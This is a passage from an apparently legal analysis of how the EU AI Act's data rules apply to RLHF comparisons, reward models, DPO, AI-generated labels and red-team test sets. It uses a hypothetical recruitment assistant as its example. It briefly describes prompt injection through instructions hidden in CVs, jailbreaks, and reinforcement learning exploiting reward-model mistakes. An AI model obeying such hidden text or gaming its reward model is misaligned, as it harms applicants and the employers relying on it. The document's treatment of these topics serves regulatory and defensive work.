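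Article 4c would have exempted a provider from the requirements if it excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, acted in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. A laboratory might therefore have kept its feedback data outside Article 10 by adding a sentence to its terms of use. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including quality of service requirements*.

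### Parliament's Article 28b

Parliament preferred to regulate the models themselves. It adopted its amendments in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary. The amendments define a "foundation model" as a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, according to Digital Policy Alert's copy.

Article 28b(2)(b) of the European Parliament's amendments would have required providers to "process and incorporate only datasets that are subject to appropriate data governance measures". Those measures would have had to include examining the suitability of the sources and possible biases, and reducing the biases where appropriate. The duty would have applied to all models, including open-source ones, whether the provider sold them alone or inside a product.

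This draft would have regulated laboratories' preference data more directly than any other. It covered any data set that a provider processed or incorporated, whether or not the records were training, validation or testing data, so a laboratory with a stored collection of comparisons could hardly have claimed that the duty did not apply to it.

The duty was also lighter than the one in Article 10. It did not require data to be representative, complete or free of errors, or to be assessed against an intended purpose. A laboratory would have had to consider where its raters' judgements came from and whether they were biased against some group, but not to recruit raters who matched a particular population.

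Article 28b(4) of Parliament's text would also have required providers of generative models to train them with adequate safeguards against producing illegal content. Red-team labels are commonly used for such training, and another paragraph would have governed the data used for it.

### The final compromise

On 28 November 2023 the Council's presidency sent member governments a compromise on general-purpose models. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) describes its provisions as "only very limited obligations". The compromise dropped Parliament's data governance duty but would require providers to evaluate their models, document them, inform downstream providers, comply with copyright law, publish a training summary and make generated content detectable.

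Part of the Council's idea remained. If customers could use a general-purpose system directly for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have had to meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements. Chapter V as adopted also omits that rule.

The negotiators knew about human feedback when they wrote the model rules. The compromise included a draft annex on technical documentation, which gave "reinforcement learning with human feedback" as an example of the alignment and fine-tuning that providers should describe. The annex covered training data in a separate point, but this does not necessarily support the narrow reading of Article 10. The point on alignment and fine-tuning concerned the measures a provider had taken, and the point on data did not exclude any kind of training data.

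The final Annex XI still mentions alignment and fine-tuning, but it omits the example and requires only providers of models with systemic risk to describe them. It is stricter than the draft in another respect, because it adds wording on unsuitable sources and identifiable biases, the two subjects of Parliament's data duty. Part of Article 28b seems to have survived as a duty to document checks for these problems, although Parliament had wanted to require providers to carry them out.

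The Digital Omnibus of 2026 left this arrangement in place. Article 4a(2) extends the permission to process sensitive personal data to model providers, but states that it "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. Although that statement applies only to Article 4a(2), it shows that the legislators revisited bias in models and chose to add a permission.

### Whether the division leaves a gap

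When the Council was preparing its position, BusinessEurope, a federation of European business associations, objected that broad regulation of general-purpose systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". The Act's strictest duties depend mainly on what people use AI for. The same model can write a birthday message or rank job applicants, and the harm that Article 10 is meant to prevent arises only in the second case.

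This objection has some force for feedback data. A laboratory cannot judge whether its raters are sufficiently representative without knowing what the model is for. Comparisons that suit a programming assistant may be poor guidance for a tool that assesses asylum claims. The company that builds the asylum tool knows its purpose, so it can better judge whether the raters are representative.

According to the presidency's note, however, both the Council and Parliament had added their rules to distribute responsibilities along the value chain "more fairly", rather than leave everything to that company. The recruitment example shows why one might call the final result a gap. The firm knows how employers will use the assistant but has never seen the supplier's comparisons, and Article 53 does not require the supplier to examine them for bias. The same comparisons may also influence hundreds of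 other products, and if none of those is high-risk, nobody has to check them under Article 10.

BusinessEurope's argument is stronger against the Council's plan than against Parliament's. Whether data is representative depends on what the model is for, but a laboratory can look for some biases without knowing that. It can check, for example, whether raters preferred answers that assumed a nurse was a woman and an engineer a man. Article 28b required roughly that much. This duty was fairly modest, so proportionality alone does not explain why the legislators dropped it.

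Still, the legislators made this choice knowingly. A court that disliked the result could not change it by extending Article 10 to companies that provide only a model.

### What the drafting history proves

The drafting history is good evidence about who has to comply. The Council and Parliament each wrote special provisions to place data duties on suppliers of general-purpose technology, which would have been largely unnecessary if Article 10 already bound those suppliers. The final Act contains neither set of provisions. A laboratory therefore has good grounds to say that it owes no Article 10 duties as the provider of a model.

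The laboratory's comparisons may still fall under Article 10 if they end up in a high-risk system. A law that exempted flour mills from allergen testing would not also exempt the bakeries that use the flour. Chapter V governs a company's obligations for its model, and Article 10 governs its obligations for its high-risk system, even when both depend on the same records.

Parliament clearly intended the two sets of duties to apply together. Besides adding Article 28b, it amended Article 28 so that the provider of a foundation model built directly into a high-risk system would have to supply the information, technical access or other help needed to meet the high-risk obligations. Those obligations would still have applied to the system if the duty on the model had been deleted.

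Article 4a(1) of the Council's draft provided that, apart from a few listed articles, general-purpose systems "shall only comply" with the requirements written for them. The adopted Chapter V has no such clause, and under recital 97 the rules for general-purpose models and those for AI systems can both bind the same company.

Article 53(1)(b) also requires model providers to give downstream providers of AI systems the information they need to comply with their own obligations under the Act. Under Annex XII, that information includes the type and origin of the training data and how it was curated. This suggests that a model's earlier training data can matter to the provider of a high-risk system, although the information is also useful for other duties, such as technical documentation under Article 11.

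However, Annex XII does not require the supplier to tell the recruitment firm how many data points it used, how it selected them or how it looked for bias. The authorities can ask to see all of this under Annex XI, even though it is the firm that has the Article 10 duty. This suggests that the legislators did not expect downstream providers to audit all of a supplier's data, and it is a better argument for limiting Article 10 than the deletion of Article 28b.

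The deletion is ambiguous. Some negotiators may have thought that data duties made no sense for general-purpose models. Others may have thought that the provider of the high-risk system would deal with any problem, and others may have conceded the point to get an agreement. Only the first reason would support an exemption for the data, and the compromise note does not show which one led to the deletion.

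## Which model's parameters each kind of feedback adjusts

A company that must comply with Article 10, such as the recruitment firm, still has to work out which of its records the article covers. The European Commission's text of Article 3(29) defines training data as data used to train an AI system "through fitting its learnable parameters". The word "its" makes this definition hard to apply to feedback data, because developers usually train several models to produce the one they release. A rater's judgement may adjust the released model or only a helper model that never leaves the company.

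Engineers use different symbols for the parameters of these models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the mathematics of feedback training, uses θ (theta) for the parameters of the policy model and φ (phi) for those of the reward model. For each technique, it lists the input data and the resulting parameters. The table below applies the legal definition to six kinds of training signal, on the assumption that the provider of a high-risk system trains with them.

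| Training signal | Parameters it fits directly | Training data under Article 3(29)? |
|---|---|---|
| Written demonstrations | Policy model | Plainly |
| Comparisons for a reward model | Reward model | Arguably; plainly if the reward model also runs in the released system |
| Comparisons for direct preference optimisation | Policy model | Plainly |
| AI-generated comparisons | Policy model or reward model | As for human comparisons; the written principles usually not |
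| Automatic checks | Policy model | No human feedback involved; the problems and answer keys arguably |
| Users' ratings after release | None until the provider trains on them | Not while they sit in a log; afterwards as for comparisons |

### Demonstrations

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the policy model to imitate written answers. The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the written answer. The loss is high when that probability is low. If the model gives a short answer a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61, and if training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69.

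Zeng and colleagues' procedure fits θ to demonstrations without an intermediate model, so demonstrations plainly meet the definition.

Prompts also help determine how θ changes. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last revised in September 2026, explains that developers leave the prompt out of the loss so that the model learns to write answers rather than predict users' questions. But the model still reads the prompt when it computes the probability of the answer, so a CV in a demonstration's prompt affects how θ changes even though the model never has to reproduce it.

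### Comparisons that fit a reward model

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts the outcome of a comparison from two scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives to answers A and B. The logistic function, σ, turns the difference between the scores into a probability, so adding 100 to both scores would not change the probability.

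Suppose the recruitment firm's reward model gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69 per cent chance that a rater will prefer A. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the rater chose B, which had a predicted chance of 31 per cent, the loss is 1.17. Training adjusts φ in small steps to reduce the average loss over all 20,000 comparisons. An adjustment that moved the scores to 1.5 and 0.3 would raise the predicted chance of A to 77 per cent and cut the loss for a rater who chose A to 0.26.

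None of this changes θ. When the reward model is finished, the assistant still writes exactly the summaries it wrote before.

The comparisons affect the assistant in the next step, reinforcement learning, which uses CVs from a separate collection of prompts with no human judgements in it. The algorithm adjusts θ to maximise

average score − β × distance from the original model

The distance, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, grows as the model's probabilities move away from their starting values, and β sets its weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution to this problem, which is to multiply each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

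Suppose the assistant could write only summaries A and B, started with a probability of 0.5 for each, and β is 0.5. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the best policy would be e^(0.8/0.5), or about five, times as likely to write A as B, so it would write A about 83 per cent of the time. A real model has too many possible answers for anyone to compute the best policy this way, so the algorithm approximates it by generating answers and reinforcing those with high scores.

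The raters' choices have thus changed the assistant's behaviour considerably, although the calculation that adjusted θ used none of their comparisons. It is debatable whether those comparisons are training data for the assistant.

Rejection sampling makes the classification easier. The policy model writes many answers to each prompt, often 10 to 30 or more according to Lambert. The developer then fine-tunes the policy model on the answers the reward model scores highest, as if they were demonstrations. Those answers are plainly training data, while the comparisons only helped to decide which answers were selected.

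In best-of-N sampling, the reward model instead picks among several answers while people are using the product. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use more computing power per query. If the recruitment assistant drafted eight summaries of every CV and showed the recruiter the one the reward model scored highest, the reward model would be a working part of the high-risk system. The comparisons used to train it would then have fitted the system's own parameters, so they would plainly be training data.

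### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to omit the separate reward model. Their exact solution gives the best policy for any set of scores, and they rearranged it to recover the scores from the policy. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model, plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Since only differences between scores matter, the extra term cancels out. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for direct preference optimisation:

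Loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β ln[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

A is the answer the rater preferred, and B is the one the rater rejected. π(A) is the probability that the model in training gives to A, and π₀(A) is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to A.

At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose after some training the model is twice as likely as before to write A and half as likely to write B. With β at 0.5, the expression in the outer brackets is 0.5 × ln 2 − 0.5 × ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Since σ(0.69) is 0.67, the loss has fallen to 0.41. Each step changes θ more when the model ranks the pair wrongly.

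In this calculation, training adjusts only the policy model's parameters. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the preference data as training the policy itself, and so compares the method to supervised learning. The comparisons clearly meet the definition.

Direct preference optimisation is also common. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and Tülu 3 among the models whose developers used it or a variant. Studies generally find that it gives slightly worse results than reinforcement learning, but it is cheaper and much easier to run.

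### Labels that a model generates

Human judgements are expensive, so many developers now have a language model compare answers instead. The earliest documented large-scale example is Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Lambert describes two parts. In one, a model answers a prompt, then checks and revises its answer against several written principles in turn, such as not encouraging violence. Anthropic then fine-tunes the model on the revised answers. In the other, a model reads two answers together with a principle and picks the better one. These choices replace human raters' choices in training.

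The generated records are the data set. The revised answers are used to fit θ, as demonstrations are, so they clearly meet the definition in Article 3(29). The generated comparisons meet it to the same extent as human ones, because the definition does not depend on who or what produced the data.

The principles themselves are closer to the recruitment firm's written policy on summaries. A model uses them as instructions while it labels, but training does not adjust any parameters to match their wording. They fit better under the "relevant design choices" in Article 10(2)(a). That could change if a developer included their text in the training examples. Lambert reports that OpenAI trained reasoning models such as o1 with a method that refers to the company's written behaviour policies. Any policy passages in the training examples would also be training data.

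A rubric, a list of criteria for marking answers to one particular prompt, is harder to classify. In an example that Lambert reproduces, the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, and the ten criteria include that there are exactly five and that each comes from a different culture and period. A judging model applies the criteria to produce a reward. Because the developer stores a separate rubric with each prompt, the rubric is part of the training example, unlike a general principle, and is arguably training data.

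Human judgements can still be used at an earlier stage. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human preference comparisons to train a model that writes rubrics for research reports, then uses those rubrics to produce rewards for training another model.

Some preference pairs are built without comparing the answers. Lambert reports that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took every preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and every rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion. These pairs are not human feedback data, but they are training data when direct preference optimisation uses them.

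Exempting generated labels because no person made them would make little sense. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but not very biased, and AI-generated data as biased but not very noisy. For example, models used as judges tend to rate their own answers higher than others. Article 10(2)(f) requires providers to look for consistent bias of this kind if it could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination.

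### Automatic checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program instead of a judge to check the model's answers. The program might check whether the answer to a mathematical problem matches the known solution, or whether code passes its tests. Training then adjusts θ to make successful answers more likely. Since no person judges the answers, this training involves no human feedback data.

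Article 10 may still apply to the rest of the material. The program's scores help to fit θ, but they may exist only briefly during training. The provider does store a collection of problems and correct solutions, which the fitting uses at every step, so that collection is arguably a training data set.

The content of the answer key matters more than whether the checking is automated. If the recruitment firm used a program to check that summaries stay under 150 words, there would be little to examine for bias. But if the program checked whether the assistant ranked applicants as recruiters had in the past, the answer key would consist of human judgements about applicants. Those judgements would carry the same risk of discrimination as any other hiring records, even though they would not be feedback on a model's outputs.

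### Users' ratings after release

Many products ask users for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some also show two answers and ask which is better. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce such a request from ChatGPT and presume that OpenAI will use the choice to train a future reward model. Outsiders often have to presume how a company uses these choices. Lambert explains that some applications use them to train later models, while others use them only to compare models.

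A logged rating becomes training data only when the provider uses it to fit a model's parameters. The training technique then matters in the same way as it does for paid raters. A choice between two answers can be used to train a reward model or for direct preference optimisation. A single thumbs-up has no rejected answer to compare it with, but Lambert mentions Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, an algorithm that trains models on such one-sided signals. When a recruiter types "too long, try again", the assistant uses the remark to write its next answer, so the remark is input data unless the provider later trains on the conversation.

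Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that documentation designed for fixed data sets misses much of what happens after release, because a system in use generates new data and changes the conditions under which it collects them. In their example, a predictive policing system sends more patrols to areas with more recorded arrests, and those patrols then make more arrests there. They cite Articles 10 to 14 of the draft EU AI Act among governance rules, and criticise such rules for often assuming that systems don't change.

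Two provisions of the adopted Act partly meet this criticism. Article 10(2)(f), in the Future of Life Institute's copy, calls for particular attention to bias where outputs influence later inputs. Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to develop them in a way that removes or reduces, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

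Ratings can create a loop of this kind. Suppose the recruitment assistant writes smoother summaries for applicants with unbroken careers, and recruiters give smooth writing a thumbs-up. If the firm trains on the ratings, the next version and the ratings it receives will probably both favour those applicants more.

Article 15(4) would apply to an assistant that updates itself from ratings while recruiters use it, whether or not the ratings are training data. It applies less clearly if the firm collects ratings for a year and then trains a new version separately, since the system in use has not continued to learn. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) make a similar distinction when they describe adaptiveness as self-learning that changes a system's behaviour "while in use". Article 10(2)(f) does not require the system to learn during use,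 so it is more useful for occasional retraining, but it applies only if the ratings are part of a training, validation or testing data set.

The Act's checks still apply when a firm retrains a system after release. Under Article 3(23), an unplanned change after release is a substantial modification if it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, including Article 10. If the firm planned the retraining from the start, the original conformity assessment should have covered it.

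### How developers now combine the techniques

Developers of the leading models no longer follow the sequence that made ChatGPT famous, which was one round of demonstrations, one reward model and one round of reinforcement learning. Lambert traces the change through models whose developers published their methods. Training for OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, used about 10,000 demonstrations and a reward model trained on comparisons for 33,000 prompts. Training for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million instruction-and-answer examples, mostly AI-generated, then about a million preference pairs and roughly 10,000 prompts with automatic checks. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, was trained mainly with automatic checks, but the last stage also used reward models for general preferences.

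By 2026 several developers had adopted multi-teacher on-policy distillation. They give a model some general fine-tuning, then train copies of it, called teachers, in particular fields through further fine-tuning and extensive reinforcement learning. They then train a final model, the student, to reproduce the skills of all the teachers. Lambert counts nine teachers for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude have not published their full methods.

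Distillation raises the same legal difficulty as reward models. Comparisons may adjust a teacher model's parameters through direct preference optimisation, but the user receives only the student model. The demonstrations and domain records used to train the teacher raise the same difficulty.

### Whether the AI system includes its reward model

On a literal reading, comparisons used to fit only a reward model are not training data for the assistant. The recruitment firm sells a system made up of a policy model, an interface and other software. The reward model has its own parameters, and the firm could delete it on the day of release without affecting the product. Article 99 sets fines for breaches of Article 10, which gives a court some reason not to read the word "its" broadly.

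The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system seem to support this view. They describe reinforcement learning systems as learning from their own experience through a "reward" function, without explicit labels. The data for the reinforcement learning stage would then be the assistant's own summaries and their scores, and the raters' choices would belong to an earlier step.

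But the guidelines are not binding, and their main example is a robot arm that learns to grasp objects. The arm's surroundings provide the feedback, since it either holds the object or drops it. A language model has no surroundings that provide feedback on whether a summary is good, so the reward model provides it instead, as Lambert explains. Developers fit the reward model to human preferences, which makes it much closer to the guidelines' account of supervised learning, in which people label e-mails as spam or not spam and a system learns from the labels.

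The definition can also reasonably be read more broadly. It covers data "used for training an AI system", and the firm collected its comparisons only for that purpose. The training does fit the assistant's learnable parameters, but Article 3(29) does not require each record to enter the calculation that adjusts them. On this reading, "through fitting" describes the kind of training, and the comparisons would count as training data because they determine the target of the fitting.

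Article 10(1) supports the same reading. It covers high-risk systems that use techniques involving "the training of AI models with data", with "models" in the plural, and requires providers to develop those systems "on the basis of" suitable data sets. A reward model is an AI model, and the firm developed its assistant partly on the basis of the comparisons. But the meaning of "training data" in Article 10 comes from the Act's definition, so Article 10(1) alone cannot settle what that definition covers.

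The guidelines give the wider reading some further support. In them, the European Commission distinguishes an AI system's building phase from its use phase, and accepts that some elements of the definition may be present in only one of them. It also includes maximising a cumulative reward among the objectives a system can have. One could infer that a reward model is part of the system during the building phase. This inference has limited support, because the passage on phases explains when software qualifies as an AI system and does not list the system's components. A defender of the literal reading could add that an objective is a design choice, not data. That is true of a reward that engineers write as a formula, but the firm obtained its reward by fitting a model to 20,000 judgements.

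Distillation gives a stronger reason to reject the literal reading. Suppose the firm trained a specialist recruitment model on 50,000 past applications, distilled it into a smaller model and sold only the smaller one. If training data included only data used directly to fit the released model's parameters, the applications would fall outside the definition. Article 10 would then not cover the records the system learned about recruitment from, or any bias in them. A court that found this result unacceptable would have to accept that data can train a system through another model.

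The wider reading needs a limit, because developers use many helper models, such as a speech recogniser that turns recorded interviews into text. It would be excessive to treat every recording that trained the speech recogniser as training data for the recruitment assistant. A sensible limit would be whether the provider used the records to determine what its own system should learn. The firm's comparisons and the interview transcripts would then count as training data, but the speech recogniser's training recordings would not, because someone else used them to build a general tool.

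Even if a court preferred the literal reading, the firm could not ignore the comparisons. If it stores the summaries and scores that adjust θ, those records are a training data set, and the scores act as labels. Article 10(2)(b) and (c) would require the firm to manage the origin of those data and how it labelled them, and it could hardly explain where the scores came from without describing the raters' choices. But Article 10(3) would then apply to the summaries and scores, not the comparisons, so the firm might escape a direct duty to make the comparisons representative.

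### Different duties for the same comparisons

Under the literal reading, the firm's choice of algorithm would decide whether Article 10 covers its comparisons. All 20,000 would have to meet the quality criteria if the firm used direct preference optimisation, but none would if it used them to train a reward model. Lambert stresses that the two approaches solve the same problem "with literally the same data", and Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimisation from the same objective used in reinforcement learning.

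Different duties could be justified if the technique changed the risk. The Act sometimes distinguishes between techniques. For systems that involve no model training, Article 10(6) applies the data requirements only to testing data, since the provider has no training data to examine. But a provider that uses preference comparisons has the same file of them to examine under either method.

The two methods behave differently in practice, but the difference is a reason not to exempt reward models. Direct preference optimisation, in its basic form, learns only from the answers in the file. A reward model scores answers that no rater has seen, so it can extend a bias in the comparisons to new cases. Reinforcement learning also searches for answers with high scores and may find some that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Lambert calls this over-optimisation and gives it as a reason for the penalty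 on moving too far from the original model.

EU law's general principle of equal treatment also requires an objective reason for treating comparable situations differently, and one is hard to find here. If the assistant describes an applicant unfairly, the applicant suffers the same harm whichever algorithm the firm chose. The exemption would also favour larger companies, because reinforcement learning needs more computing power and expertise than direct preference optimisation.

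The wider reading is therefore more persuasive, at least where the provider trained the reward model itself and used it to train the high-risk system. It is less certain than the result for direct preference optimisation, because it depends on reading "through fitting its learnable parameters" to include fitting them by means of another model. To avoid this uncertainty, a provider can apply the same checks to its comparisons under both methods, which should take about the same amount of work because the records are identical.

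## Red-team labels and evaluation ratings

Besides its 20,000 training comparisons, the recruitment firm has 500 held-out comparisons and 1,000 red-team labels. It does not use the last two sets to train the model that writes the summaries, but Article 10 covers validation and testing data as well as training data. In the European Commission's text, Article 3 defines all three by use, so the firm has to classify each record by how it uses it.

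The table assumes that the firm sets aside 100 of its 800 filter labels to decide how strict the filter should be.

| Records | Use | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| 500 held-out comparisons | To choose between versions of the assistant | Validation data |
| 700 red-team labels | To fit the filter | Training data |
| 100 red-team labels | To set the filter's blocking threshold | Validation data |
| 200 red-team labels | As a final test before release | Testing data, though this is open to argument |
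| The same 200 labels, a year later | To train the next version's filter | Training data for the next version |

### Choosing between versions

Suppose the firm has trained ten versions of the assistant with different settings. For each held-out comparison, it checks whether each version gives the higher probability to the summary the rater chose. A version that does so in 360 of 500 comparisons scores 72 per cent, and the firm keeps the version with the highest score.

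This closely fits the definition of validation data in Article 3(30). If the versions differ in the number of passes over the training data, for example, the firm tunes that setting by keeping the best version. The definition also gives preventing overfitting as one aim, and developers commonly do this by keeping whichever version does best on examples outside the training set. That counts against an objection a provider could raise, that merely comparing finished versions does not qualify because the definition joins evaluation and tuning with "and".

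New ratings can be validation data for the same reason. If raters compare new summaries from two versions of the product and the firm keeps the version they prefer, their ratings have shaped the product. If the firm has already chosen a version and only wants to confirm that it is good enough, the ratings are closer to testing data.

The firm could not use the same 500 comparisons both to pick the best version and to test it. Suppose all ten versions actually agree with the raters 70 per cent of the time. With 500 comparisons, chance typically moves a score by about two percentage points, so the best of the ten would probably score around 73 per cent by luck. Article 3(32) requires testing data to provide an "independent evaluation", and a score that the firm used to pick the winner is not independent.

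The Act does not specify what the evaluation has to be independent of. At a minimum, the data should not have been used to build the system. A stricter reading would also require testers who did not build it. Researchers sometimes take a similar precaution. For example, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) excluded participants' ratings of the results of their own attacks to avoid self-assessment bias.

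### Training a filter or a refusal

The filter runs inside the product that employers buy, unlike a reward model that the firm deletes before release. The 700 labels used to fit the filter's parameters are therefore clearly training data.

The filter gives each text a score, and the firm blocks texts that score above a threshold it chooses. This threshold is not a learned parameter, so the 100 labels used to choose it are validation data.

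Red-team labels can also train the assistant itself. The firm could pair a harmful output with a polite refusal and record the refusal as the better answer, which produces an ordinary preference comparison. Or it could use the labels to find prompts that the assistant handles badly, and have someone write a good answer to each. Those answers are demonstrations, and so training data. The firm would be using the labels only to choose prompts for the training set, so a court might treat them as part of data preparation under Article 10(2)(c). In either case, the firm would have to manage the labels properly.

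Training the filter on attacks can lead it to block honest applicants. If the testers hid most of their instructions in CVs with Polish names, the filter might learn to treat such names as a warning sign. Article 10(2)(f) requires the firm to look for this sort of bias, which would be easy to miss in a data set that people think of as a security tool.

### The final test and later reuse

Suppose 12 of the 200 attacks in the final test succeed. The firm adjusts the filter until it stops all 12, then repeats the same 200 attacks and gets a perfect score. That score shows only that the firm has fixed the failures it knew about. The firm has used the labels to tune the system, so they now resemble validation data, and an independent test needs new attacks. Since developers usually red-team a product to fix it, many red-team labels will never be testing data.

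If the firm instead releases the assistant and adds the 200 labels to the filter's training set a year later, the labels become training data for the next version but remain testing data for the version already on the market. Under Article 18, in Osborne Clarke's copy, the firm must keep the technical documentation for the version already on the market for ten years after its release. The next version needs a different final test, because a filter is likely to do well on attacks it was trained on.

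Paragraphs 2 to 4 of Article 10 apply to both training and testing data. If red-team labels already counted as testing data, reusing them for training does not change the quality criteria they must meet. If they did not, reuse brings them under Article 10 for the first time. A firm that plans to reuse its red-team labels for training therefore gains little by arguing that Article 10 did not cover the original test.

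Article 3(32) also limits testing data to data used to evaluate a system before it goes on the market or into service, so labels from attacks on the released assistant are not testing data for that version. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends red-teaming both for the technical file and for monitoring after release. Only the labels in the technical file could be testing data, unless the firm later uses the monitoring labels to train or test a new version.

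### Whether attacks test "expected performance"

Under the Act, testing data must serve to confirm the system's "expected performance". *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes a United States government definition of red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". Looking for flaws is different from confirming performance. Article 3(18) defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that does not accord with that purpose. On a strict reading, then, a test of how the assistant responds to misuse cannot confirm its performance.

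Red-teaming would then belong to risk management. Article 9(2)(b), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers to evaluate the risks that may emerge under foreseeable misuse. Article 9(6) requires testing to identify the best measures against risks and to ensure that the system performs consistently and complies with the high-risk requirements. Exploratory red-teaming fits the first purpose, and a final test with a pass mark fits the second. Under Article 9(8), the provider must define that pass mark in advance as metrics and "probabilistic thresholds".

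Article 15 may also apply. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read Article 15(4) as protection against unintentional causes of failure, such as errors and unusual data, and Article 15(5) as protection against deliberate attacks. Most red-teaming would come under Article 15(5), but that paragraph concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties".

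In the recruitment example, an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is an outsider trying to alter the assistant's output, which is what Article 15(5) describes. An employer who tells the assistant to mark down everyone over fifty is entitled to use the product they bought, so that request looks more like foreseeable misuse under Article 9. The distinction is less clear if the employer uses a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, because Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks nearer to cybersecurity.

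The hidden instruction also shows why the strict reading of "performance" goes too far. Article 3(12) includes the "specific context and conditions of use" in a system's intended purpose. Employers will use the assistant on CVs from applicants, some of whom will try to cheat. If it ranks an applicant first because of a hidden sentence, it has failed at the task the firm sells it for.

Article 13 supports the wider view because it requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider has tested the system and "which can be expected". Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to "perform consistently" in all three respects. If a provider must state an expected level of resistance to attack, data that confirm this level can reasonably count as testing data. The case is weaker for the employer's discriminatory request, which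 falls outside the assistant's purpose.

Articles 9 and 15 do not prevent Article 10 from applying either, since the Act's requirements overlap and one final test can fall under all three. Engineers also tend to classify red-teaming as testing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), which cites the US cybersecurity agency CISA, treats it as a subset of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, but this engineering classification does not determine how the law classifies it.

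The answer matters most to providers that do little or no training of their own. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on a compliance checklist for recruitment tools that use another company's model without fine-tuning it. If Article 10(6) applied to such a tool, only the testing data would have to meet the quality criteria.

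### Whether attacks can be representative

If the 200 labels are testing data, they must be "sufficiently representative". But red-teamers choose inputs that are likely to cause failures, so their inputs differ from ordinary use. A red-team set that matched ordinary use would consist almost entirely of harmless CVs and would reveal very few failures.

Article 10(3) measures representativeness against the intended purpose and does not require a data set to match real-life frequencies. The 200 attacks can be representative by covering the kinds of attack the assistant is likely to meet. An applicant might hide text in white letters or in a file's metadata, in any language that employers accept. Article 10(4) supports this approach because it requires data to reflect the setting where people will use the system.

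The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models contains a similar idea. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code as requiring signatories to match their evaluations to the capabilities of potential misusers and the expected context of use. The Code does not bind the recruitment firm, but it shows that an adversarial test can have a realistic target population, namely the likely attackers.

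Article 10(3) also lets a provider meet the standard through a combination of data sets. Suppose the firm adds a test on 2,000 ordinary CVs to its 200 attacks:

| Test set | Cases | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CVs | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5 per cent |
| Attacks | 200 | 20 | 10 per cent |
| Both, simply added together | 2,200 | 30 | 1.4 per cent |

The 1.4 per cent describes nothing that employers will experience. If one CV in a thousand contains an attack, the expected failure rate in use is

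0.999 × 0.5% + 0.001 × 10% ≈ 0.51%

The firm should therefore report the two rates separately, or weight them by how common attacks are. The ordinary set then shows how the assistant normally behaves, while the attack set covers cases too rare to appear in an ordinary set of that size.

Technical practice fits this reading well. According to Nolte and colleagues, researchers often measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on altered data, which may include attacks. A smaller difference means a more robust model. *Reality Check* (2025) proposes combining red-teaming with field testing to find out whether weaknesses found by attackers also appear in regular use. Article 9(7) allows providers of high-risk systems to test in real-world conditions.

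However, one data set can make up for a defect in another only if it contains the missing information. If all 200 attacks were in English, adding 2,000 ordinary CVs in five languages would not show how the assistant handles a hidden instruction in Italian.

### Adversarial testing under Article 55

The supplier of the firm's general-purpose model may also have to red-team it. Article 55(1)(a), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

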